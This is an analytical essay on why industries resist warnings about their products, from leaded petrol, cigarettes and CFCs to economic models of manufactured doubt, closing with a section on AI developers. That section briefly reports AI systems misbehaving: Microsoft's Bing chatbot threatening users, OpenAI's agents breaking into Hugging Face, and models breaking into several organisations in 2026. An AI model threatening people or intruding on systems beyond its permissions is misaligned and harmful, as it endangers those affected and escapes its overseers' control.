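Leaded petrol and CFCs shared an inventor and a manufacturer, but lasting American rules on leaded petrol came about fifty years after the first public warnings, while the first national rules on CFCs came after four. The table lists conditions that might explain such differences. Its last column gives the time from the first prominent public warning to the first lasting American rule that carried penalties.

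| Case | Who warned | Makers' stake | Users' stake | Substitute | Who controlled the research | First response | What came before change | Years to binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Outside scientists | Large expected profits from a new product | Cheap extra power | Alcohol and benzene blends, at uncertain cost | Mostly the lead industry, for four decades | Reassurance without data | Independent measurements, and catalytic converters that lead ruined | About 50 |
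| Cigarettes | Doctors and statisticians | Almost their whole business | A strong habit | None that satisfied smokers as well | Universities, with rival work paid for by the companies | Health claims in advertisements, then a joint campaign | The Surgeon General's report of 1964 | 15, to a warning label |
| Pesticides | A biologist and author | Growing sales | Harvests and income | Few reliable ones | Firms, universities and government | A legal threat and attacks on the author | A presidential inquiry, public protest and a new regulator | 10 |
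| Car safety | Doctors and crash researchers, later Nader | The cost of redesign | Comfort and convenience | Belts and padding, by the 1950s | Mainly Cornell, partly with carmakers' money | General Motors blamed drivers, while Ford advertised safety | Senate hearings and the spying scandal | 12 |
| CFCs | University chemists | About 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue | Small for spray cans, larger for cooling | Known by the late 1970s, but dearer | Universities and government, partly with industry money | DuPont called the theory speculation and paid for research | Consumers gave up aerosols; later, the ozone hole | 4 for aerosols, 13 for the treaty |
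| Fossil fuels | Outside scientists, and Exxon's own in private | Most of their revenue | Cheap energy | Expensive, and often sold by other firms | Universities, governments and Exxon | Silence, then public doubt | Pressure on reputations, which brought only partial change | About 30, to modest rules for cars |
| Recombinant DNA | The researchers themselves | Experiments and credit, but no sales yet | No users yet | Weakened bacteria, later synthetic genes | The researchers, with public money | A voluntary pause | Their own warning, then local protest | 3, in one city; no federal law |

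These counts are rough. The figure for fossil fuels would fall to about 20 if the warning were dated from the 1988 Senate hearing, and a cigarette packet label is a much weaker rule than a ban. There are also more conditions than cases, so nearly any explanation will fit some of the rows, and the cases that don't fit are more useful than those that do.

### Profit

Le Menestrel and Rode give profit as the main reason companies carry on after a warning. A company weighing costs and benefits normally counts harm to other people only if that harm might lead to a lawsuit, a new rule or a damaged reputation. Concern for reputation is often a weak restraint, because the public may not have heard the warning or may not feel affected by it, and customers rarely reward a firm for revealing bad news about its own product. A company may also find it cheaper to influence public opinion than to change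 its product.

Most of the table fits this explanation. The makers of petrol additives, cigarettes, pesticides, cars and fuel all expected to do better by continuing much as before. But the size of the financial stake doesn't reliably predict how hard a group resists. DuPont could easily have managed without its CFC income, but it still opposed further rules for twelve years. The biologists had no sales, yet by 1977 many were lobbying against a federal law as energetically as any trade association.

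The profit explanation would fit the biologists if we counted scientific credit, or the freedom to do experiments, as a kind of profit, but then it would also fit almost anything that anyone might want to keep. Profit alone also can't explain Ford's safety campaign of 1956. Ford and General Motors sold similar cars to similar customers, and no law required Ford to act, but Ford took the risk of promoting safety while General Motors advertised styling. To explain that difference, we would also need to know what each company expected its customers to buy.

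A few industries have backed warnings about harm that others were causing them. Le Menestrel and Rode describe oyster growers at Arcachon in France, who feared damage from TBT, a chemical used in paint to keep boat hulls clean, and strongly supported restrictions on it. Beekeepers suspected early on that the insecticide Gaucho was poisoning their bees, and fought to have the evidence recognised. When catches declined off Newfoundland, inshore cod fishers blamed the offshore fleets. They protested and commissioned a report, which attracted press coverage and eventually led officials to reconsider how many fish were left.

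These trades were protecting their income, just like the companies they opposed. They could also notice harm early because they watched their oysters, bees and catches every day. Le Menestrel and Rode think such cases are a minority, which makes sense because harm often falls on scattered people with no trade association, such as smokers' families or children who live near busy roads.

Something similar eventually happened with leaded petrol. By then, according to Kovarik, it had made up about 90 per cent of American petrol for more than four decades. Carmakers had wanted lead for their engines, but now they needed catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum in those converters, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol. General Motors had also sold its share of Ethyl, so it had much less to lose.

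The Environmental Protection Agency also restricted lead on health grounds. According to papers from the Oxford Lead Symposium, it did so because it feared that someone might invent a converter without platinum, which would have removed the technical reason for taking lead out of petrol. Companies challenged the health rules up to the Supreme Court and lost. Carmakers had an engineering reason to accept unleaded petrol, but the health rules made the change harder to reverse.

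### Scientific uncertainty

A company can cite uncertainty as a respectable reason to wait. Le Menestrel and Rode give the example of beryllium, a metal that can sicken workers who handle it. By the late 1990s, nobody could reasonably doubt that the existing exposure limit failed to protect workers. The manufacturer Brush Wellman then started more research and held a conference to promote the need for still more before anyone set a new limit.

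Companies did not always resist less as the evidence improved, as they should have if uncertainty were the cause of resistance. DuPont did resist less in March 1988, but the cigarette makers began their joint campaign only after researchers had published strong evidence. Exxon's memo about emphasising uncertainty also came after a decade of work by its own scientists.

Who had to provide the proof also mattered more than how uncertain the harm was. General Motors put leaded petrol on sale in early 1923, when nobody knew whether the exhaust fumes would poison the public. Kehoe wanted critics to prove harm before sales ended. In 1974, biologists stopped their riskiest experiments with altered bacteria when nobody knew whether the bacteria would infect people. Berg's committee wanted more knowledge before those experiments went ahead.

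An economic model suggests why a campaign might even grow as the evidence against a product gets stronger. Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, imagine a government that sets rules according to what citizens believe. Scientists think a product is harmful with probability p. The industry can pay for reports that it is harmless, and citizens mistake each report for independent research. After m reports, the citizens' estimate of the probability of harm is:

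p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × rᵐ)

Here r measures how reliable people think a single experiment is. If they think experiments are right three times out of four, r is 3, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the industry wants citizens to put the chance of harm at only 10 per cent. It needs four reports when scientists are 90 per cent sure of the harm, and just over six when they are 99 per cent sure.

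The industry therefore spends nothing while scientists think harm unlikely, because it has little to gain. Once they become more worried, it spends more and more to keep public concern at a level it can tolerate. At some point this costs more than it is worth, and the industry suddenly stops.

DuPont's sudden reversal in March 1988 seems to fit Bramoullé and Orset's model, as do the departures from the Global Climate Coalition around 2000. But the cigarette companies kept promoting doubt for decades after most experts had agreed that smoking was harmful. The model could explain this if promoting doubt cost little compared with the profits from cigarettes, which is probably true. However, without knowing the costs in advance, nobody could use the model to predict when a particular industry will stop resisting.

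Bramoullé and Orset's model is more helpful on research funding. In it, a government that follows public opinion may fund research badly because it benefits when citizens feel reassured, and an independent funding agency always reduces the resulting losses. Leaded petrol is the case in the table where people most needed such an agency. But companies can cause a long delay without controlling the research, as they did on climate change, where universities and governments did most of the research.

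### Gaps in regulation

A company may also resist because the law lets it. Le Menestrel and Rode point out that regulators often depend on information that only the company has, and that some agencies have to promote an industry as well as police it. Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' incomes and food safety when mad cow disease appeared. The US Department of Energy had to produce nuclear weapons cheaply and protect the workers who handled beryllium.

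Several cases in the table fit this pattern. In 1925 the Surgeon General had no power over leaded petrol, and pesticide makers could demand registration from the Department of Agriculture, which ran its own spraying programmes. The National Institutes of Health also had a double role, because it paid for most recombinant DNA research and wrote the rules for it, but its first guidelines were strict. It could cut off a laboratory's funding, a stronger threat than any the Department of Agriculture could make against a pesticide company. It also answered to scientists who had themselves asked for rules.

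The CFC case is the closest to a controlled comparison, and it is the best evidence in the table that regulation can change how an industry responds to the next warning. American and European companies made the same chemicals, but only the Americans had faced an aerosol ban, and DuPont later accepted worldwide limits more readily than its European competitors. The companies differed in other ways, and DuPont may have been closer to producing substitutes. Still, the American ban had already removed much of the profit DuPont would have had to defend, and the company feared further rules at home.

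### Psychology and business culture

Managers can also fail to believe bad news. People tend to neglect dangers they haven't experienced, especially if the harm is far in the future, and they read ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Le Menestrel and Rode add that managers may think a company serves society best by maximising profit, which makes it easier to dismiss a conflict between profit and society's interests.

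They quote a former president of Manville, an American asbestos company, who called denial the blunder that cost thousands of lives and destroyed an industry. He said managers throughout the company knew about the hazards but could not, or would not, accept how much harm would eventually result. He has a reason to attribute his own company's disaster to self-deception rather than deliberate lying, so we shouldn't rely on his word alone.

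This explanation is hard to test against the cases in the table because it depends on private beliefs. Claude Teague's review for R.J. Reynolds and Exxon's climate projections show that people inside those companies understood the danger, but not that the chief executives believed it. General Motors' view that safety was the driver's job seems a better example of culture, since the company held it for years and many drivers agreed. But Ford was in the same industry and took a different view, at least for one season.

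A company's culture can change after a disaster. Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of asbestos claims. In 1986 it learned that its fibreglass might be linked to a higher rate of cancer among workers, and it voluntarily labelled the product as possibly carcinogenic, although its lawyers were reluctant. It took nearly five years to establish that the excess of respiratory cancer was too small to justify the label. According to Le Menestrel and Rode, the company benefited from its caution anyway. However, few firms will have been through a bankruptcy like Manville's before they receive such a warning.

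### The tactics that companies share

Companies with very different products have resisted in similar ways. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide company Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose physicists disputed climate science. They identified 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt. All five groups used these:

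- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting respected people to defend the industry's position
- misrepresenting data, for example by picking out only the favourable results
- using exaggerated language, such as calling research "junk science"
- influencing governments and laws

Another six tactics, including hiding damaging information and blaming other causes, appeared in four of the groups. Attacks on opponents appeared in only two, so the attacks on Carson and Nader may be less typical than their fame suggests.

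Goldberg and Vandenberg call the five shared tactics the most effective, but their count of which groups used each tactic can't show whether the tactics worked. The count also depends on which groups they picked. For example, they found straw man arguments only among the climate sceptics, but Monsanto had used one in its parody of Carson, which depicted a ban she never proposed.

A more serious problem is that every group in the study was already known for misleading people. A company that was right to dispute a warning might also criticise weak studies, hire experts and lobby politicians. Without such companies for comparison, we can't tell how well the list separates manufactured doubt from honest disagreement. Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that some tactics have legitimate uses, and they give more weight to hiding evidence than to holding a conference. That weighting seems right, since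 an honest company has little reason to hide its results.

*Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) models when a company benefits from attacking the group that warns about a problem. In the model, a policymaker has to spend time, staff and political effort on any new rule. The campaign group knows how serious the problem is, but the policymaker can't tell whether the group is moderate or would demand strict rules however minor the problem. The company tries to make the policymaker suspect that the group would demand them anyway.

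This works only when the burden of making a rule falls within a certain middle range, where trust matters most. Roughly, if the burden is very light, the policymaker may act even on a doubtful warning, and if it is very heavy, even a trusted warner won't succeed.

In the model, a company can create suspicion by paying for a public investigation of the group's bias, but it must commit to publishing the result even if the group is honest. It can instead support a think tank that hides how biased it is and sometimes disputes real dangers. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon cite the case of climate scientist Ben Santer. In 1996 Frederick Seitz, chairman of the Marshall Institute, accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of changing an international report to deceive policymakers. Santer had in fact edited his chapter to answer comments from other scientists. Forty colleagues signed his reply, but the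 newspaper removed their names, so he appeared to be defending himself alone.

The model also helps explain why General Motors did so badly against Nader. An investigation that finds nothing makes the warner more credible. The company had tried to avoid that risk by investigating him in secret, but the investigation became public.

### When contesting a warning pays

We can combine profit, delay and the law in one simple calculation. Leaving ethics aside, a company gains by contesting a warning if:

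(yearly profit from the old product − yearly profit from the best alternative) × years of delay > cost of the campaign + added liability

Added liability means the extra compensation the company can expect to pay because it fought the warning and went on selling the product. Suppose the old product earns $100 million a year more than the best alternative, a campaign costing $10 million a year will delay a ban by five years, and continuing to sell creates a one in ten chance of having to pay an extra $1 billion. The delay is worth $500 million, so after subtracting $50 million for the campaign and $100 million in expected liability, the company comes out $350 million ahead.

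The next table changes one condition at a time. All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Profit from delay | Cost of campaign | Added liability | Gain from contesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good substitute, weak liability | 500 | 50 | 100 | 350 |
| The company has a substitute that earns only 20 a year less | 100 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| No good substitute, but a 60 per cent chance of paying 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 600 | −150 |
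| The same, but the company can pay only 400 before going bankrupt | 500 | 50 | 240 | 210 |

A substitute makes a company more likely to reform only if the company can make money from it, as DuPont hoped to do. If other firms would sell the substitute instead, the company has another reason to resist. According to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, ethyl alcohol had much the same effect in engines as lead. But it was much less attractive to General Motors because many other firms could make it, whereas the Ethyl Corporation controlled the lead additive.

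Rules can also determine whether a substitute is profitable, as they did with CFCs. In such an industry, a substitute may not appear until companies expect a rule.

Strict liability makes delay more expensive, but bankruptcy can weaken this effect, as the last row of the table shows. Time also weakens it, because many of the harms in these cases took decades to appear. If the company would pay the $600 million thirty years from now, and it discounts future money by 7 per cent a year, the payment is worth only about $79 million today. Courts may also require victims to prove that one company's product was a substantial cause of their illness, which is difficult when they have been exposed to many hazards.

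Le Menestrel and Rode cite the argument that asbestos was so cheap in Britain because families, the health service, insurers and building owners bore the cost of the damage. They recommend considering assurance bonds, which make a company deposit enough money to cover possible harm before it starts a dangerous activity. The money would then be available even if the company went bankrupt, but someone would still have to estimate the harm in advance, when there is the least evidence.

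Liability can even encourage denial. A company that has sold a harmful product for years may fear that admitting the danger will help people who sue over past sales. Contesting the warning protects it from some of those claims but creates new ones. Cigarette makers were in this position by 1954. A company that hasn't launched its product has no past sales to defend, which is a good reason to settle who will pay for harm before a product spreads.

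### Why users resist

Users mostly reject warnings for different reasons than makers do. They don't usually profit from the product, although farmers profited from using pesticides. They want to protect their habits, comforts and household budgets, and they often know less than the makers.

In these cases, how much people had to give up seems to explain their response better than whether the risk was personal or shared. Shoppers gave up aerosols, which were easy to do without, to protect an ozone layer that no single shopper could save. Drivers refused seat belts that could have saved their own lives but were a nuisance on every trip. Smokers would have had to give up cigarettes they craved.

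The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* reaches a similar conclusion from health scares that the council considered baseless or exaggerated. The council found that whether people banned a product or forgot about the scare generally depended on the product's role in their daily lives, not on the size of the risk. This is only modest support, because the council had a case to argue and chose its own examples, but it suggests that convenience may affect how people respond to mistaken warnings as well as correct ones.

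Le Menestrel and Rode describe habits of thought that make it easier to carry on despite warnings. At pensioners' parties, retired workers see only the colleagues who survived and conclude that the dust can't have been so dangerous. People can also worry about only so many things at once, so a recession may distract them from a distant hazard. And they tend to take one precaution and then stop, as smokers who switched to filtered cigarettes may have done.

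Companies can add to this reluctance. EUCAM's *A scientific investigation explained through a short film* (2022) summarises an experiment that compared industry-sponsored messages with messages from other sources. The industry messages left people less certain about a product's risks, or falsely certain. The effect was greater among people who said they knew little or a moderate amount about the subject. This suggests that industry campaigns can shape what users believe, but people's answers just after reading a message are weak evidence of whether they would give up a product such as cigarettes.

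Much resistance arose without an industry campaign. Drivers knotted their seat belts to silence a buzzer that carmakers had installed, and doctors kept smoking even before the cigarette companies began working together. A regulator who blames all such behaviour on industry propaganda may therefore miss simple improvements, such as a more comfortable belt or a substitute that works as well as the original product.

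### False alarms and the choice of cases

One objection is that these conclusions come mostly from warnings that proved right. People write books about leaded petrol and cigarettes because of the harm they did, but few write about companies that ignored baseless warnings. If we study only the famous cases, we will overestimate how often resistance is a mistake.

Some claims in the historical cases were mistaken. The biologists overestimated the danger of their experiments, and Nader seems to have been wrong that the Corvair was unusually dangerous. But the main warning held up in most of the cases in the table.

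Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Their paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, counts a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, gives this threshold as 67 per cent confidence or more.

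Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a leaf disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials wrongly believed could cause cancer in people.
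- The US Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food, because of unfounded fears for consumers' health.

The swine flu programme shows that a reasonable warning can lead to a harmful mistake. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million people received them, and the programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the records indicate that the committee never really discussed this.

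Only saccharin and food irradiation resemble the warnings in the table, because the other two cases concerned natural diseases. So the review found very few clear cases in which authorities wrongly restricted an industry's product.

Not all of the other 84 cases were true warnings, though. Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation, and cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers or where removing one risk would have created another. If all the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than thirty.

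The definition also leaves out alarms that changed behaviour without changing the law. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies later found no link. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner call this an unregulated alarm. But many British parents refused the vaccine and vaccination rates fell, so it was still a false alarm in the broader sense.

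Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but criticised how the researchers decided that a risk was real. He objected that they treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. In his view, such criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

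Whether a warning counts as true can depend heavily on judgment, as with acid rain. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A government programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-elevation spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore classed it as a real risk. That is reasonable, but a simple division into true and false would hide the exaggeration in a warning that forests in general were dying.

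The 88 cases were complaints about regulation, most of them taken from a few critics' books, so four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, even if we accept every classification. To estimate that rate, we would need a fair sample of all warnings. Hansen and his colleagues conclude that concern about false alarms isn't a reasonable argument against future precaution. Their review shows that critics have often complained about warnings that were right or still undecided, but it can't support such a sweeping conclusion.

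Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a sample that was closer to fair. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's list, so that he could judge them with decades of later evidence. Warnings from scientists working in a conventional way at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those that reached the press from officials or campaigners. Knowing the source of a warning can therefore help someone who has to respond early, though it doesn't justify ignoring warnings from everyone else. Mazur also points out that acting on a false warning can damage the credibility regulators will need for the next one.

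A better design would choose the cases at random. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, though they were asking whether Europe or the United States regulates risks more strictly. They gathered nearly 11,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged duplicates to leave 2,878 risks, and drew 100 at random. Two researchers then judged which side had the stricter rules for each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004.

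Earlier writers relied on small sets of prominent cases, and some concluded that the United States was more cautious until the 1980s and Europe was more cautious afterwards. In the random sample, Hammitt and colleagues found no significant difference on average and only a modest shift towards greater caution in Europe after about 1990. The most common pattern was no difference. This is a good reason to distrust general rules based on famous examples.

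Hammitt and colleagues did not examine whether each warning proved right, or how long governments took to act after people first became aware of a risk. Researchers could adapt their method to study both. They would draw warnings at random, record how each industry first responded, and have a separate group judge the later evidence without knowing that response. They would still miss some forgotten scares, because the original lists came mostly from academic studies of risks that people already worried about.

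Until someone does such a study, we can't use the table to estimate how often industries resist warnings or how often they are wrong to do so. It probably overstates both, because historians have little to write about when a company quietly drops a dangerous idea before launch or correctly ignores a scare.

Comparisons over time within a single case are less vulnerable to this problem. DuPont sold the same chemicals before and after 1986, but its circumstances had changed, including lower profits and a greater threat of regulation. Carmakers lost their reason to want leaded petrol once they needed catalytic converters. These comparisons still come from warnings that mostly proved right, but they don't depend on knowing how common such warnings are.

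A company's resistance is also very weak evidence of whether a warning is true. General Motors resisted both the case for seat belts, which crash data supported, and Nader's criticism of the Corvair, which later tests did not support.

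## Whether the historical record predicts how AI developers behave

If the historical cases show how industries usually respond to warnings, they should help predict what AI developers will do. People who follow the AI industry disagree about this. Some expect it to repeat the cigarette makers' campaign. Others think the companies talk about distant catastrophe to draw attention away from the harm they are doing now. Some think the companies' leaders mean what they say but can't act on it while rivals keep developing AI. Still others think the warnings are overblown, in which case resisting them makes sense.

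### AI as the new tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared how cigarette makers and big technology companies funded academic research. Cigarette makers did so to look socially responsible, sway universities' decisions, influence which questions scientists ask, and find academics who might be useful to them. Abdalla and Abdalla asked whether technology companies' funding could serve the same aims.

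Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study how AI affects people. Access Now, a human rights group, later left because it found no evidence that the partnership had changed its members' attitudes. At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with ties to a big technology company. Leaked documents show that Google's publicity staff told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

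Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry money distorts research whatever the donor intends. They point out that Google used the same reasoning when it questioned a watchdog's work because Oracle, a competitor, had funded it. They don't claim that the companies set out to distort research. Nobody could prove the cigarette makers' intentions either until lawsuits opened their files.

The leaked instruction is better evidence for this view than the sponsorship. A technology company needs AI research and wants to hire the people who do it, so it would probably sponsor NeurIPS even if nobody had ever criticised AI, whereas a cigarette maker had little ordinary use for studies of heredity. A stronger test would compare industry-funded and independent studies of the same question. Health researchers made a similar comparison for tobacco and found that symposia sponsored by cigarette makers were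 skewed and of poorer quality.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which an industry says there isn't enough evidence to act yet. The paper includes three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart and invites readers to guess who wrote them. They come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

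But the same statement can be wrong in one dispute and right in another. By 1965 researchers had studied tens of thousands of smokers, whereas by 2024 no advanced model had caused mass casualties. The similar wording shows that the members of Congress could have been using a familiar excuse, but it doesn't show that they were.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that rejecting disclosure rules for lack of evidence is self-defeating, because the rules would produce the evidence. Kehoe's rule had the same flaw. Without disclosure rules, companies can keep the evidence to themselves. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers couldn't learn from it.

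They also object that five of the seventeen people who signed a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy, including a Meta vice-president, had not disclosed their ties to companies. Readers should have been told, but people with industry ties don't always argue for delay. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, then worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested after vetoing SB 1047. The report recommends requiring companies to publish information about their models, having outsiders check it, and protecting whistleblowers by law.

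The California report uses tobacco as a warning about secrecy. Cigarette makers lobbied for a one-line warning on each packet and fought stronger versions, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Weak federal rules then overrode stricter state efforts. The current fight over preemption could end the same way, with a weak federal AI law overriding California's and New York's. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies share the cigarette makers' motives or will follow the same path.

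### Distant dangers as a diversion

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette executives' meeting at the Plaza Hotel but argues that AI companies do the opposite of what those executives did. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the companies overwhelm the public with possible future dangers so that present ones look small. Their warnings also suggest that only the people who build such powerful systems can control them. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which really could cause a catastrophe, always played the danger down.

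Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the timing. Official American and European papers on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 discussed problems such as discrimination, but not the collapse of society. Executives began to warn about extinction in the spring of 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated their wording and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

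Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic's safety policy has focused on possible catastrophes from the start and neglected harm from existing models. People have already used Anthropic's Claude in fraud schemes and to steal data from the Mexican government.

The timing fits other explanations too. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and alarmed many people who had no product to protect, including Bengio and Russell. The warnings about catastrophe also led Californian legislators to write SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta then fought, whereas a diversion should have produced less regulation. Sixteen American states passed laws on chatbots despite the talk of extinction.

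In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responds to a June 2026 Anthropic report on AI systems that build their successors. He imagines Ford publishing a report warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, then saying it can't do anything because less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe such warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

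This leaves out a company that believes the warning about its product but also believes that stopping alone would make things worse. Ford's customers would be safer if Ford stopped selling the trucks, whatever its competitors did. People would gain much less if one AI company stopped and another built the dangerous system anyway. But any company can give this excuse, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is sincere.

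Newport wants AI companies to behave like normal consumer companies, explain the benefits of their products and affirm that they don't intend to cause a catastrophe. The historical cases are a good reason to reject the last part of that advice, since cigarette and leaded petrol makers gave the public that kind of reassurance, and a company that hides its fears to spare people anxiety leaves them less informed.

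### Sincere leaders, hard competition

Dario Amodei has said AI companies should avoid becoming like the cigarette makers, who knew about dangers and didn't talk about them. In November 2025 he told an interviewer that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he said no one had. Fortune reports that he has described the commercial pressure on Anthropic as "incredible".

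On this view, a company's leaders can be honest about the danger and still do less than it seems to require, because stopping alone wouldn't help, as Jared Kaplan said of Anthropic's pause pledge. "Pacing the Frontier," which employees signed, makes a similar argument. We should therefore judge leaders mainly by the limits they will accept for all companies.

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still asked only for limited rules for now and said that stronger ones would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this timid and said it made his warnings easy to dismiss as hype. Amodei also hadn't said what evidence would be enough, and DuPont's promise about CFCs had the same weakness.

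Five months later he called for mandatory tests, and in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, he called for a slowdown. This is some evidence that he meant what he wrote in January. Cigarette makers also said they were waiting for evidence, but they demanded stronger proof whenever new evidence appeared.

Other people in the industry doubt his motives. According to Fortune, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of using its warnings to seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the company that asks for them. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, has suggested that executives who ask for heavy regulation are serving themselves (Çelebi, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives*). Earlier in his dispute with Huang, Amodei complained of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

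Rules that slow everyone down may well benefit a leading company by preserving its lead. But Huang sells chips to companies that are racing to build larger models, so he would lose from a slowdown. We can't judge whether either man is right from his interests alone.

### Exaggerated warnings

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks the warnings themselves do harm. *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse*, published in his newsletter The Batch on 8 May 2026, is mostly about unemployment. He wrote that companies were still hiring plenty of software engineers and that American unemployment was low. Like Angelo, he thinks AI companies gain from alarming forecasts, and he adds that the forecasts help justify higher prices. Business software often costs $100 to $1,000 a year per user, but $10,000 seems reasonable for a product that might replace someone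 who earns $100,000.

Ng compared this with three older fears. He wrote that worries about nuclear accidents led countries to build too few nuclear plants, that fear of a "population bomb" led governments to adopt harsh policies, and that advice against dietary fat led people to eat too much sugar. In an earlier letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to heavily regulate competitors, including makers of open-weight models.

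Ng is right that acting on a false alarm can do harm, and his account of the companies' motives is plausible. But we can't infer from his three examples how often such fears prove wrong, because he picked them. The same issue of his newsletter mentions research by Stanford economists who found falling employment in jobs exposed to AI, including software development. Ng also wrote that fears of human extinction from AI had lost their influence. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and "Pacing the Frontier" soon followed. He misjudged where the debate was heading, though these events don't show that extinction is likely.

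Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* goes back much further. In the 1470s a Venetian monk named Filippo de Strata asked the Doge to act against printing, saying it corrupted young readers and ruined scribes. Critics later made similar complaints about newspapers, radio and television. In the 1810s the Luddites, skilled English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their trades. They never numbered more than a few thousand in an industry that employed up to a million people, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to stop them. In each case far more people gained from the technology than lost, and it spread.

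But a technology can spread even when warnings about it are correct. Leaded petrol took over most of the American market after Henderson and Hamilton had warned about it. The Luddites were also partly right, since wages and living standards lagged behind profits for about three decades. The history of failed opposition may help us predict whether people will adopt AI, but it is little help in predicting whether AI will hurt them. Transformer also notes that, unlike in the past, some of the direst warnings come from the companies that build the technology.

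### Where the four views disagree

All four views can explain why an executive warns about AI and keeps building it, so this behaviour doesn't help us choose between them. The views differ in the predictions below.

| View | What it predicts that the others don't | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI repeats tobacco | Companies' files will show that they knew of harm they publicly denied, and paid for research to create doubt. | Thin. Most of the files are closed. |
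| Talk of catastrophe is a diversion | Executives privately think catastrophe is remote, and talk about it most when lawmakers turn to present harm. | Mixed. The timing in 2023 fits, but OpenAI's costly pauses in 2026 don't. |
| Competition limits sincere leaders | Companies abandon promises that bind only themselves, but accept costly limits that also bind their rivals. | Fairly good for Anthropic, which dropped its pause pledge and asked for a law. No such law has tested it yet. |
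| The warnings are exaggerated | As models improve, serious incidents stay rare and forecasts with dates fail. | Mixed. Some forecasts about jobs have failed, but models broke into several organisations in 2026. |

More than one of these views can be true. A company may sincerely fear a catastrophe that never comes and also deny in court that its chatbot hurt a teenager.

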